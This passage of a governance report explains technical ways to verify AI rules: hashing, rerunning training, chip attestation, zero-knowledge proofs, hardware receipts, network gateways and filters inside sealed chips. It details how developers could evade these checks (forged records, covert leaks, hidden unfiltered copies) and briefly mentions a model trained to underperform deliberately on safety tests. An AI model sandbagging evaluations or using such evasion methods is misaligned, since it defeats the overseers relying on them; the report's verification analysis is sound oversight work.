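1. The developer saves a snapshot of a model, computes its hash and sends only the hash to the verifier.
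2. The verifier stores the hash with the date.
3. Months later, the verifier asks to check the snapshot. The developer supplies it inside a secure facility that nobody can copy it out of.
4. A computer there hashes the file again. If the two hashes match, this is the file the developer had on that date.

Once the developer has committed to hashes of its logs, it can no longer rewrite them after learning what an auditor is looking for. But it could have hashed a false log, or left out a training run by never hashing the run's records.

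### Running the work again

The verifier can check whether a record is true by repeating some of the work. For a training run, the developer commits to hashes of its code, its training data and a series of model snapshots. The verifier picks pairs of neighbouring snapshots at random. A separate cluster trains the earlier snapshot of each pair on the recorded data and compares the result with the later snapshot. For a chatbot, the cluster runs a random sample of recorded prompts and compares the answers with the recorded ones.

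Repeating 1% of the 69-million-chip-hour run in the earlier example would take 690,000 chip-hours, or about 29 days on 1,000 chips.

Both sides have to trust the cluster that repeats the work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that the verifier supply, guard and operate the machines so that it can trust the results. The developer would control what leaves the building, perhaps releasing only a "yes" or "no" for each check. Harack and colleagues propose that governments build and guard a neutral data centre together. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call such shared infrastructure "a tall order".

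A dishonest developer could try to produce a record that a verifier can reproduce but that describes work the developer never did. It could hide finished weights in the "training data" and write code that copies them into the model. It could also join the records of two different runs, so that every segment except one is genuine. A verifier that repeats ten of 1,000 segments has a 1% chance of picking the false one.

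*Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists several defences. The verifier can run tests that need little compute on every segment, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights. It can also require random starting weights and a random order for the data, which makes it much harder for the developer to steer training towards a result chosen beforehand. A random order doesn't work when the model generates its own data during training, as often happens in reasoning training. Researchers have tested these defences only in limited experiments, and someone may find a new way round them.

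Rerunning a computation may not exactly reproduce even an honest record. Chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and a developer could exploit a verifier's tolerance for small differences to cheat. This problem is getting smaller. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, point out that DeepSeek has published software that makes the computations of a large commercial model exactly repeatable, apparently with little loss of speed.

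### Sealed chips and remote attestation

With a trusted execution environment (TEE), the verifier can run its check on the developer's own chips. It relies on remote attestation, a signed statement from the chip about which software it is running:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key, which the chip's owner can't read, and publishes the information that others need to recognise its signature.
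2. The developer and the verifier agree on a program, such as a safety test, and both read its code.
3. The chip loads the program into the TEE, hashes it, and signs the hash together with a random number that the verifier has just sent. The random number shows that the statement isn't an old one.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the hash. Both sides then send in their data, encrypted so that only the agreed program can read it.
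5. The program runs and releases only the result they agreed to share.

This also protects the verifier's secrets. A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon contains dangerous knowledge, and a developer that has seen the questions can train its model to pass.

The method could also help the European Commission confirm that it is testing the model that customers use. One TEE could hash the weights during the test, and another could hash the weights used in the public service. If the models are the same, the two hashes should match.

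The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have demonstrated the basic approach. They inspected one another's code and ran it on private data from more than one organisation, according to Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*. Harack thinks regulators could use this approach at scale now for commercial models. He would not rely on it for state secrets, because the chip makers didn't design the hardware to resist a determined attack by a country like the United States or China.

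The record of such security features supports his caution. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports that a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security chip in 2020. In 2024, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's versions of these technologies. Manufacturers can often fix software flaws remotely, but a flaw in the circuits usually lasts for the life of the chip. Replacing four million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

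Each attestation covers only one job, so a developer could withhold the attestation for a job it wanted to hide. The paper suggests giving each chip a counter that records how many attestations it has signed and that the owner can't turn back. A verifier who received 40 attestations from a chip whose counter read 41 would know to ask for the missing one.

### Proofs that don't depend on the chip

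A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. A developer could use one to prove that an answer came from the model with a certain hash, without revealing any of the weights. The proof is mathematical, so the verifier doesn't have to trust the developer's chips.

It may seem that the verifier would have to repeat the whole calculation, but checking can be much cheaper than calculating. Suppose a developer has multiplied two square tables of numbers, A and B, each with n rows and n columns, and claims that the result is C. The ordinary method takes about n³ multiplications. The verifier can instead pick a random column of numbers, r, and test whether:

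A(Br) = Cr

This takes about 3n² multiplications, which for an n of 10,000 is 300 million instead of a trillion. A wrong C will almost certainly fail the check. Zero-knowledge proofs use more elaborate random checks and disguise the numbers so that the verifier learns nothing from them.

Language models process a prompt through a series of layers, which makes it possible to split the proof into parts. *NanoZK* (2026) does this as follows:

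1. The developer publishes a commitment to the model's weights.
2. It runs the model and hashes the intermediate result after each layer.
3. It makes a separate proof that each layer turned one result into the next. Different computers can work on these proofs at the same time.
4. The verifier checks that the commitment belongs to the announced model, and accepts the answer only if every proof is valid.

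The developer, who produces the proof, needs far more computing time than whoever checks it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an older system called zkLLM and found that proving one inference by a model with 7 billion weights took 388 seconds, while checking the proof took 2.4 seconds.

Newer systems are much faster. *Sable* (2026) compares several by the time they take per weight per token, in picoseconds (trillionths of a second). zkLLM took 30.2 on an older chip. Sable takes 0.48 to 0.75 on a faster chip but does not yet hide the weights. FlashProve hides them and takes 0.56 on an H100, counting only the weights the model uses for each token.

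At FlashProve's speed, a model that uses 100 billion weights for each token would need 0.056 seconds of proving per token, or 56 seconds for an answer of 1,000 tokens. The inference itself takes about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. On the chip in the earlier example, averaging 40% of its top speed, that comes to:

2 × 10¹¹ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 0.0005 seconds

The proof therefore takes roughly 110 times as long as the work it proves. Few companies would accept that for every answer. But a developer could commit to all its answers and prove only one in a thousand, chosen by the verifier, which would add only about 11% to its computing. Longer conversations would take more computing to prove, since FlashProve's figure is for a context of 1,024 tokens.

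Proving a whole frontier training run is still far from feasible. If the proof also took 110 times as long as the training, proving the 145-day run would occupy the same 20,000 chips for more than 40 years. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) instead proves small samples of training. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving one 512-token sample took 131 seconds, plus about half an hour to commit to the weights. A training run on 20 trillion tokens contains about 39 billion samples of that size.

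*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* offers a compromise that requires less computation. The developer commits to all the intermediate numbers, which takes about 6 milliseconds, and then reveals only those along a path through the model. Each check also reveals the weights along that path. The method's security depends on an assumption about how models behave, which the paper supports with experiments, not a cryptographic guarantee.

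### Hardware that issues receipts

None of these proofs adds up the work behind a model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes hardware that would. Each AI chip would share a sealed enclosure with a "guarantee processor", a second chip that sees the data and instructions going in and out. The second chip would produce receipts:

1. It counts the operations that go into each intermediate result and can record hashes of the data used.
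2. When the result moves to another enclosure, a signed receipt goes with it.
3. The guarantee processor there adds its own chip's work to the total.
4. When training ends, the processors combine the receipts into a single statement and keep the details private.

If three groups of chips contributed 4 × 10²⁵, 3 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to one model, the regulator would learn only that the total was below 10²⁶ FLOP. With receipts, the regulator could distinguish one large training run from many small ones, which it can't do with a power meter.

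If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would wipe its secret key and could no longer sign receipts. The owner could also set the device to disable the AI chip.

The same hardware could block forbidden jobs as well as report them. Whoever set the rules would then have great power over everyone who owned the chips, so the proposal suggests several countries might have to approve each rule. It also describes a version that verifies compliance without blocking jobs.

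A developer might still get around a compute limit by training several models separately and connecting them later. Each model's receipt would show a total below the limit. The guarantee processors could not easily detect that the models were parts of a larger system, although that system would probably work less well than one large model.

According to the proposal, strong physical security and good verification methods for this hardware could take several years to develop. But Scher and Thiergart thought one version could be ready in less than two years and added to existing chips.

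### Recording what enters and leaves the building

A verifier can also monitor the data centre's connections to the outside world instead of the AI chips. Taps inside the cluster would capture more, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calculates that each could fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less. Much less data enters or leaves the site.

In June 2026 Cankaya and colleagues published a design for a gateway there. It aims to stop a developer from running undeclared work and getting the results out. An outgoing answer would go through the following steps:

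1. The gateway overwrites parts of each packet's address information that could hide a message. For example, a sender can usually choose a port number, so picking 5000 or 5001 could signal a 0 or a 1.
2. It holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that the gaps between them can't carry a code.
3. It hashes the contents in groups and sends the verifier only the hashes.
4. The developer keeps the full contents, with a note of which prompts and answers belong to each hash.
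5. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random. The developer sends the matching records to a secure facility, which runs the prompts again and checks that the answers produce the same hashes.

This design works with encrypted traffic because the developer cooperates. TLS usually ends at a server near the edge of the data centre, so the gateway can sit just behind that server and hash readable data. If the internal links are encrypted too, the gateway hashes the encrypted data, and the developer stores the session keys with its records. The secure facility can then use those keys to decrypt the traffic after the session ends, even under TLS 1.3.

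Neither side has to trust a processor supplied by the other. Passive splitters, which divide the light in an optical fibre, give each side a copy of the signals it needs to check. The developer can see that only hashes reach the verifier, and the verifier can see that nobody has changed them. The random values in step 1 come from a digital coin flip. Each side's device commits to a number, both devices then reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines them, so neither side can control the result.

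Anyone can work out what data a hash covers if there are few possibilities. If each hash covered a single token, the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so tokens in a model's vocabulary and see which one matched each hash. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that hashing about 100 packets together prevents this.

Storage is affordable. By one estimate, a developer with 100,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens a second each would have no more than 1,260 petabytes of records a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

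### How many records to check

The verifier does not have to check every record. If a share p of the records is false and the verifier checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With 3,200 checks, a developer that misreports 0.1% of its records has about a 96% chance of being caught:

1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.96

The total number of records makes no difference, so a larger data centre doesn't need more checks.

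Whether 0.1% is a small enough share depends on the rule being checked. If the share of records misreported equaled the share of chips misused, 0.1% would be about 100 chips in a cluster of 100,000, far too few for a secret frontier training run. A stolen model would be a much smaller share of the traffic, since two terabytes of weights are about 0.00016% of 1,260 petabytes. If somebody sent the weights out disguised as ordinary answers, 3,200 checks would have about a 0.5% chance of catching any of them. The verifier would need around 1.9 million checks for a 95% chance.

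A dishonest developer could also hide about 0.1 bits of data in each token of the model's real answers. At that rate, a fully used cluster of 200,000 chips could leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the computations exactly repeatable would reduce how much data could be hidden this way.

The gateway does not detect work whose results stay inside the data centre, so a developer could break a rule on internal use without sending anything out. To detect such work, Cankaya and colleagues would add taps to the internal network and an account of how heavily the chips had been used.

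### What exists and what is still a design

| Method | What people have shown | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes | They are in everyday use | A trustworthy way to make sure the developer hashes everything |
| Repeating the work | Small experiments on training records; repeatable computations for a large commercial model | A jointly trusted data centre, and reliable ways to detect forged records |
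| TEEs | A private test involving the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and OpenMined | Chips that can resist a major power |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Proofs of single inferences by large models, and of small samples of training | Affordable proofs for every answer or for a whole frontier training run |
| Hardware receipts | Related security features in existing chips | The sealed enclosure and the guarantee processor working together |
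| Gateway | Most of the components, and a slow software simulation | The device itself, and tests by people trying to defeat it |

Some of the gateway's components already work in demanding settings. Germany's stock exchange, for instance, uses dozens of similar network devices to time-stamp trades. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months.

Regulators don't need to wait for all of this. The EU's AI Office can already demand access to a developer's weights, so a TEE would mainly reduce the number of people who have to see the developer's secrets. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical inspection can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. The more advanced schemes matter most between governments that would not let each other's inspectors read their files.

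### Sealing the site

The gateway's records are complete only if all data leaving the site passes through it. A second cable or a hidden radio transmitter would let data bypass it. People have even sent data by varying a building's heat or power use. The developer owns the building and employs its staff, so the verifier would probably have to inspect the site during construction and keep cameras there afterwards.

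How much a slow leak matters depends on what is being sent. At 1,000 bits a second, sending out a two-terabyte model would take about 500 years. But a secret project may only need to send out one short result, such as the answer to a military question, and no practical set of inspections could rule that out.

If inspectors do control the cables, they can check some rules without much other technology. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the bandwidth between small groups of chips, perhaps 128 in each. Sending text answers takes very little bandwidth compared with training. For a model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each, one full exchange of adjustments between chips is 200 gigabytes, which would take more than five and a half hours over a link limited to 10 megabytes a second. The chips could keep serving customers but would be nearly useless for a large joint training run, and the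 inspectors would not need to see any code. Decentralised training would weaken this check.

### Trusting the chips

A verifier has little reason to trust a TEE's signed statement if it thinks the chip's maker is helping the other side. China and the United States might each reasonably doubt chips made in the other country. The verifier could take a random sample of chips apart, layer by layer, and compare them with the published design. Harack and colleagues note that this destroys the sampled chips, and that nobody can inspect the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

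This is the best argument for separate devices such as the gateway. They can use older, simpler chips that both sides can inspect or manufacture together. Harack and colleagues think such devices might take only months to build and install, while new features inside AI chips would take years to reach enough data centres. They also suggest running a TEE-based scheme alongside one based on network hardware, so a cheat would have to defeat two systems that don't share a weak point.

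Even a perfect gateway can't rule out chips at another site, so these methods still need chip registries and supply records.

### A valid proof of the wrong thing

A proof establishes only the specific claim being proved. If a developer proves that it trained a model with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, the model may still be dangerous. A TEE can show that a model really passed a safety test, but the test may have been poor, or the developer may have trained the model to underperform deliberately on dangerous tasks.

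Some rules depend on facts outside the computer. A model that searches a program for security flaws does the same calculations whether its user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* acknowledges that the hardware cannot distinguish the two uses. Determining the user's purpose would require other evidence, such as the customer's identity.

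Precise statements are much easier to write about training than about safe deployment. "No model used more than 10²⁶ FLOP" is already close to something a computer can check, but a regulator would first have to turn "The safeguards are adequate" into specific tests with passing scores. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats writing such rules as a separate, unsolved problem.

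## What can be checked when users' conversations are also private?

Rules on deployed models are hard to turn into precise tests, and some are also becoming harder to check. Several large companies now offer AI services where they keep no record of conversations or can't read them at all. The argument that nobody can enforce rules on private activity is strongest here, because a conversation may be the only evidence that someone used a model to plan an attack.

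In an ordinary hosted service, the developer decrypts each prompt and usually keeps a copy for a while. Under zero data retention, the developer still handles readable text but doesn't keep it. With confidential inference, the developer runs the model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed area of a chip, so that it can't read the conversation. A user who downloads a model's weights and runs them at home doesn't need a provider.

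| Arrangement | What the developer can check | What an auditor can check | What a regulator can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hosted service | Conversations as they happen, and recent logs | Samples of the logs, and whether the filters caught what they should have | The same records, by legal order |
| Zero data retention | Each request as it passes, and the filters' verdicts | The filters and their verdicts, but no past text | The verdicts; the text only if the customer kept it |
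| Confidential inference | Which program is running, and how heavily people use it | The program's code and the chips' attestations | The same code and attestations |
| Downloaded weights | Nothing after the download | The published files | The release itself, and any machine it can seize |

A regulator can also test any public hosted model through an account of its own.

### Thirty days of logs, or none

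By default, OpenAI keeps API logs for up to 30 days to look for abuse. The logs can include prompts, answers and the outputs of its classifiers. If a victim comes forward on day 45, the conversation has probably been deleted, unless OpenAI had a legal or safety reason to keep it. A regulator that wants to investigate older cases would need a law requiring longer storage.

Approved business customers can choose zero data retention, but developers still keep some data. OpenAI keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material, and staff review them. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers. An auditor could therefore count how often the classifiers flagged a customer's requests, but could not read what the customer typed.

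A filter that reads one exchange at a time can miss an attack spread over several. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and, in another, about remote access and which security tools can detect it. Each conversation looks like ordinary research, but together they suggest an attack.

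Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention on its strongest models with the release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, when it began requiring business customers to let it keep their data for 30 days. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* attributes the change to misuse that spreads over many sessions and accounts or involves credentials stolen from legitimate businesses. In August, OpenAI said it could serve its most advanced models safely without keeping business customers' data, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

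### Leaving the logs with the customer

The two companies have since arrived at similar designs. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a design in which the text stays in storage that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version that would keep the text in OpenAI's storage, encrypted with the customer's keys. An automated system looks for patterns across related conversations. If it finds one, the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI learns only the type of activity and how serious it looks. OpenAI can act on that information, and a customer who thinks the alert is mistaken can choose to share the text.

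Anthropic's version scans a rolling window of conversations for signs of stolen credentials and attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. It sends the flags to the customer, whose staff review them. Anthropic was still introducing this version in late 2026. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists 30-day retention as the default for the Fable and Mythos models, although eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention in the meantime.

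These designs preserve evidence but move it to the customer. A regulator investigating an attack would have to request it from the bank or hospital whose account the attacker used. Banks already have to keep their business messages, so this may work well for them. It works badly if the customer itself is breaking the rules, because the customer then receives the warnings about its own conduct.

Evidence of a wider attack could also be split among several companies. If someone uses stolen accounts at five companies, each may hold a fifth of the conversations. OpenAI could compare the types and times of the five alerts, but it would need permission from all five companies to read the conversations.

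OpenAI's zero data retention has never applied to conversations on personal ChatGPT plans, and the new system doesn't cover them either.

### From the phone to the sealed chip

Confidential inference goes further, because the developer can't read the text even while the model is answering. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how to build such a service. The model has to work with decrypted data, since methods for calculating on encrypted data are still too slow for large models. The design therefore decrypts the conversation only inside a TEE:

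1. The user's device asks the TEE for an attestation, which comes with a public key for sending it secrets.
2. If the attestation matches the program the device expects, the device encrypts the prompt so that only the TEE can read it.
3. The provider's ordinary servers pass the encrypted prompt along.
4. The model's weights are also encrypted. The TEE sends an attestation to a key service, which releases the decryption key only to an approved program.
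5. The TEE decrypts the prompt and the weights and runs the model. Some AI chips, including Nvidia's H100, have their own sealed area, so the data can stay encrypted on its way from the main processor.
6. The TEE encrypts the answer for the user's device.

The paper also describes a simpler arrangement in which the provider's server decrypts the prompt before passing it to the TEE. This can hide the model's weights from the cloud company, but not the conversation from the provider. A company can therefore truthfully advertise "confidential computing" and still read what its users type.

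Protecting the model's weights gives developers their own reason to build these systems. A thief who broke into the storage would find only encrypted files, and a developer could rent chips from a cloud company without revealing the model to it.

### Whom the user still has to trust

A user of confidential inference no longer has to trust every employee with access to the servers, but still depends on several other parties.

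The chip maker is the hardest party to avoid trusting, because anyone who can certify a chip's secret key can produce a genuine-looking attestation for any program without having the chip. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) calls this the most difficult part of the hardware to accept. The essay comes from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, and does not necessarily represent MIRI's views.

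Whoever runs the building has physical access to the chips and might extract their keys by tapping the connection to memory. Cameras and locked cages help against a rogue employee but do little if the owner is the attacker.

The user also relies on the people who wrote and built the program. A matching hash shows that the chip loaded the expected program, which could still contain a line that copies every conversation to another server. Publishing the source code lets outsiders look for such a line, but they also need to know that the running program came from that code. The most convincing solution is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the source code gets exactly the same file. Gloria Z says full reproducibility is not yet normal practice.

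If researchers find a serious flaw in a program, a chip running the flawed version can still produce a valid attestation. Somebody therefore has to keep track of old versions, and the user's device must reject the flawed ones. The app that makes these checks on the device often comes from the company whose servers the user is trying to check.

Even if all of this works, an eavesdropper can still study the size and timing of the encrypted packets.

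### What Apple, Google and Meta run

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI tasks too demanding for its phones and computers. The system originally ran only on Apple's own chips, but in June 2026 Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that it would extend the system to Google's data centres, using Nvidia and Intel chips. Apple keeps a permanent ledger of all the Google hardware in the system. It requires attestations for the components that could leak users' data, and these must rest on at least two independent manufacturers so that one dishonest chip maker could not forge them alone. Apple also promises to publish all the programs for inspection. But it said the protections would be phased in during a summer preview, so some were missing at launch.

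Google's *Private AI Compute* runs its Gemini models on Google's own AI chips. The user's device checks an attestation before it sends anything, and Google says the sealed environment relies on AMD's technology. An outside audit found that the system strongly protected against malicious insiders and that Google had limited the risk of exposing users' data "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so", according to The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025). This is a large exception for anyone worried about government orders, because a government would serve its order on the organisation.

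Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (2025) described the system as a way for people to use AI on their messages. It now covers whole conversations with a chatbot. Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (2026) announced Incognito Chat in May and says that not even Meta can read or save these conversations. Closing the app or locking the phone ends a session and removes its context. TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* found that on 19 August Meta's launch page still described the feature as rolling out.

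Incognito Chat shows the regulator's problem most clearly because it offers open-ended conversation with a chatbot and leaves no record by default. Private Cloud Compute mostly supports features built into Apple's devices.

### Putting the filters inside

Gloria Z's answer is to let software enforce the rules in the one place where the conversation is readable. The provider would put its safety filters inside the TEE along with the model:

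1. The provider writes a program that sends every prompt and answer through the filters. It has no other route to the model.
2. After each run, the program records how much computing it used, but not the text. It regularly adds a summary to a log that nobody can change without leaving a trace.
3. If a filter flags a conversation, the program passes it to a second sealed system, which decides what to do under its own rules.
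4. An auditor reads the program's code and asks the chips for attestations, much as a user's phone does.

The auditor doesn't have to read anyone's conversation to learn that the service applies the filters to everyone. Age limits could work similarly. The user would supply a zero-knowledge proof of age from an outside identity checker, so the AI company would not learn who the user was.

OpenAI has shown interest in the same idea. Sai Deep Tetali leads the OpenAI team that builds its private infrastructure. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a 2026 talk for the computing association USENIX, Tetali argues that sealed systems can support strong safeguards without giving staff routine access to users' data.

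An attestation shows which program the chip loaded, but it doesn't quite prove that the filters ran, because the program may have a setting that turns them off. If the hash doesn't cover that setting, the attestation is the same whether the filters are on or off. Gloria Z reports that the security firm Trail of Bits heavily emphasized such gaps in its audit of WhatsApp's design. The hash therefore has to cover every setting that affects the filters, and the program should return no answer if a filter fails.

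A provider could also run a second, unfiltered copy of the model on the same hardware, a possibility Gloria Z calls "the gaping hole in this plan". The two copies would run in separate TEEs that can't detect each other, so the filtered service would still produce perfect attestations.

Even a small share of a data centre could support a large unfiltered service. Suppose the provider diverts 1% of 10,000 chips. At the 2,000 tokens a second per chip assumed for the gateway design, 100 chips would produce:

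100 × 2,000 × 86,400 ≈ 17 billion tokens a day

That is enough for about 17 million answers of 1,000 tokens each. Ordinary users' phones would reject the unfiltered program if they checked its attestation, but a customer paying for an unfiltered model would accept it. The auditor therefore also needs an account of what all the chips are doing.

Gloria Z is hopeful that companies will pay for much of this technology themselves, because customers want private AI. This seems right for the basic sealed service. But customers have little reason to pay for protection against a provider that hides a few chips from a regulator, so somebody else will probably have to require it.

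### Could the filters become a surveillance system?

A government could use a filter that searches every chatbot conversation for bomb-making to find plans for a protest, just by changing what the filter looks for. Unlike a phone tap, which requires police to choose a suspect, the filter scans everyone's conversations, and people often tell chatbots things they wouldn't message to a friend.

Gloria Z counts the loss of privacy in the name of AI governance among the worst possible outcomes. According to the essay, a rule can control how software handles conversations without letting anyone collect them. Changing a filter changes the program's hash, so if users' devices accept only programs listed in a public log, the provider can't secretly add "protests" to the list of banned topics. Outsiders could use the same attestations to check that a government isn't using the service to spy on people.

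Requiring server software to be signed and published is a good defense against secret surveillance. A government that served a secret order on Apple would have to get a new program onto the servers. Apple's devices accept only server software that Apple has approved, so Apple would have to sign the program. Apple has also promised to publish all of this software, which would give researchers a chance to find the change.

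The reply is much weaker when surveillance is legal and open. If a parliament requires chatbots to report criticism of the government, attestation will only prove that they do so. Users could read the rule and stop using the service, but that helps little if every service has to follow it.

Many modern filters are also hard to check because they are AI models, and nobody can read a model's weights and list everything it will flag. Publishing the filter would let critics test it, but attackers could practise against their own copy until they found wording that got through. A provider could instead show the filter only to a few trusted auditors, but the public would then have to trust those auditors.

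How useful a filter is for spying depends on what information leaves the TEE. A filter that only refuses requests and reports nothing is of little use for it. From a daily count of refusals by topic, a regulator could learn something about the scale of attempted misuse without identifying anyone. A filter that sends out a user's name and the text of a conversation works like an automatic wiretap. OpenAI's alerts for business customers fall between these two, since they leave out the text but can lead to action against a particular customer. A law that requires filters could also limit what they may report, and outsiders could check that limit more easily than a promise to use the reports responsibly.

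### What nobody can investigate afterwards

Apple requires "stateless computation" for Private Cloud Compute, so its servers keep nothing from a request after answering it. This protects privacy but makes later investigation very difficult. The investigators who went to OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in worked from about 1,300 transcripts. If the agents had used a stateless service and kept no records of their own, the investigators would have had almost nothing to read.

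After an attack, police might find the suspect's phone but no conversation on it. If the AI company couldn't read its users' conversations either, it couldn't tell whether its filter had failed or the attacker had used a rival's model. Its engineers would also have trouble improving the filter, because they normally do that by studying the conversations that got past it. They would have to rely on their own testers and on users who report problems.

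Patterns across many conversations are also hard to see. To detect that one person has asked five suspicious questions in five chats, a system has to link those chats, which private services often try to prevent. Meta, for example, uses third-party routing to help hide users' internet addresses.

A TEE could keep an encrypted history for each account and run the filters over all of it, similar to how OpenAI's system works for businesses. This would restore some of the lost safety, but a flaw in the chip could expose months of conversations instead of just one. People could still avoid detection by splitting their questions among several companies.

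Tetali's talk lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges. Appeals are needed because filters make mistakes. If a service receives 100 million prompts a day and wrongly blocks one in 10,000, it turns away 10,000 harmless prompts daily. An employee of an ordinary service can read the conversation and reverse the decision, but in a sealed service the user has to hand over the private text to show that it was harmless, and may no longer have it.

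Auditing every update before release would delay urgent fixes. Suppose engineers discover on a Friday night that a certain phrase makes the model explain how to build a weapon. They can fix the filter in an hour, but the new version has a new hash, and auditors haven't read it. Waiting for the auditors would leave the flaw unfixed over the weekend. But if the company can skip the audit in an emergency, it can also claim an emergency to weaken the filter or spy on users. A reasonable compromise might be to allow the update immediately, as long as the company publishes it at the same time and has it audited within a few days.

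### Models on the user's own machine

None of these methods works once people run a model themselves. Anyone who downloads the weights can leave out the developer's filters, and a little extra training can often stop the model from refusing dangerous requests. Users also control the machine, so they can choose not to keep logs and have no reason to run the model in a TEE that reports to somebody else.

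When people run a model on their own computers, a regulator has no provider to question. The European Commission can order the developer to recall the model, but the developer can't delete those copies.

Large models do leave some users dependent on a company. A model with a trillion two-byte weights needs at least 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Compressing it to half a byte per weight reduces this to seven, which is still more than most people own. Many users will therefore rent chips or use a hosted model, and a regulator can impose duties on the company that provides either. But the cloud rules designed to catch large training runs would miss these customers. Running seven chips for a year uses about 61,000 chip-hours, while reaching 10²⁶ FLOP takes at least 28 million on the chips in the earlier example.

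In late 2026 the strongest downloadable models, which are Chinese, were also only a few months behind the best closed models on benchmarks. If the gap stays that small, a dangerous ability that first appears in a monitored service may be available without any monitoring a few months later. The gap is measured on general benchmarks, so a particular skill, such as designing a virus, could reach downloadable models sooner or take longer.

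A few months of monitored release can still be valuable. If a new model is unusually good at breaking into computers, software companies can use it during that time to find and fix their own flaws before attackers have a version that nobody monitors. But this benefit is temporary, which makes permanent monitoring of everyone's private conversations harder to justify.

Publishing the weights lets any researcher run the model, train it further and examine its internals without asking permission, and a hash shows whether two people are testing the same file. The tests may reveal a serious danger, but by then it is too late to withdraw the model. A regulator therefore has to look at the training records and test results before release, while the developer can still decide not to publish. The developers of the strongest downloadable models are in China, so European and American officials would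 probably need their cooperation or the Chinese government's.
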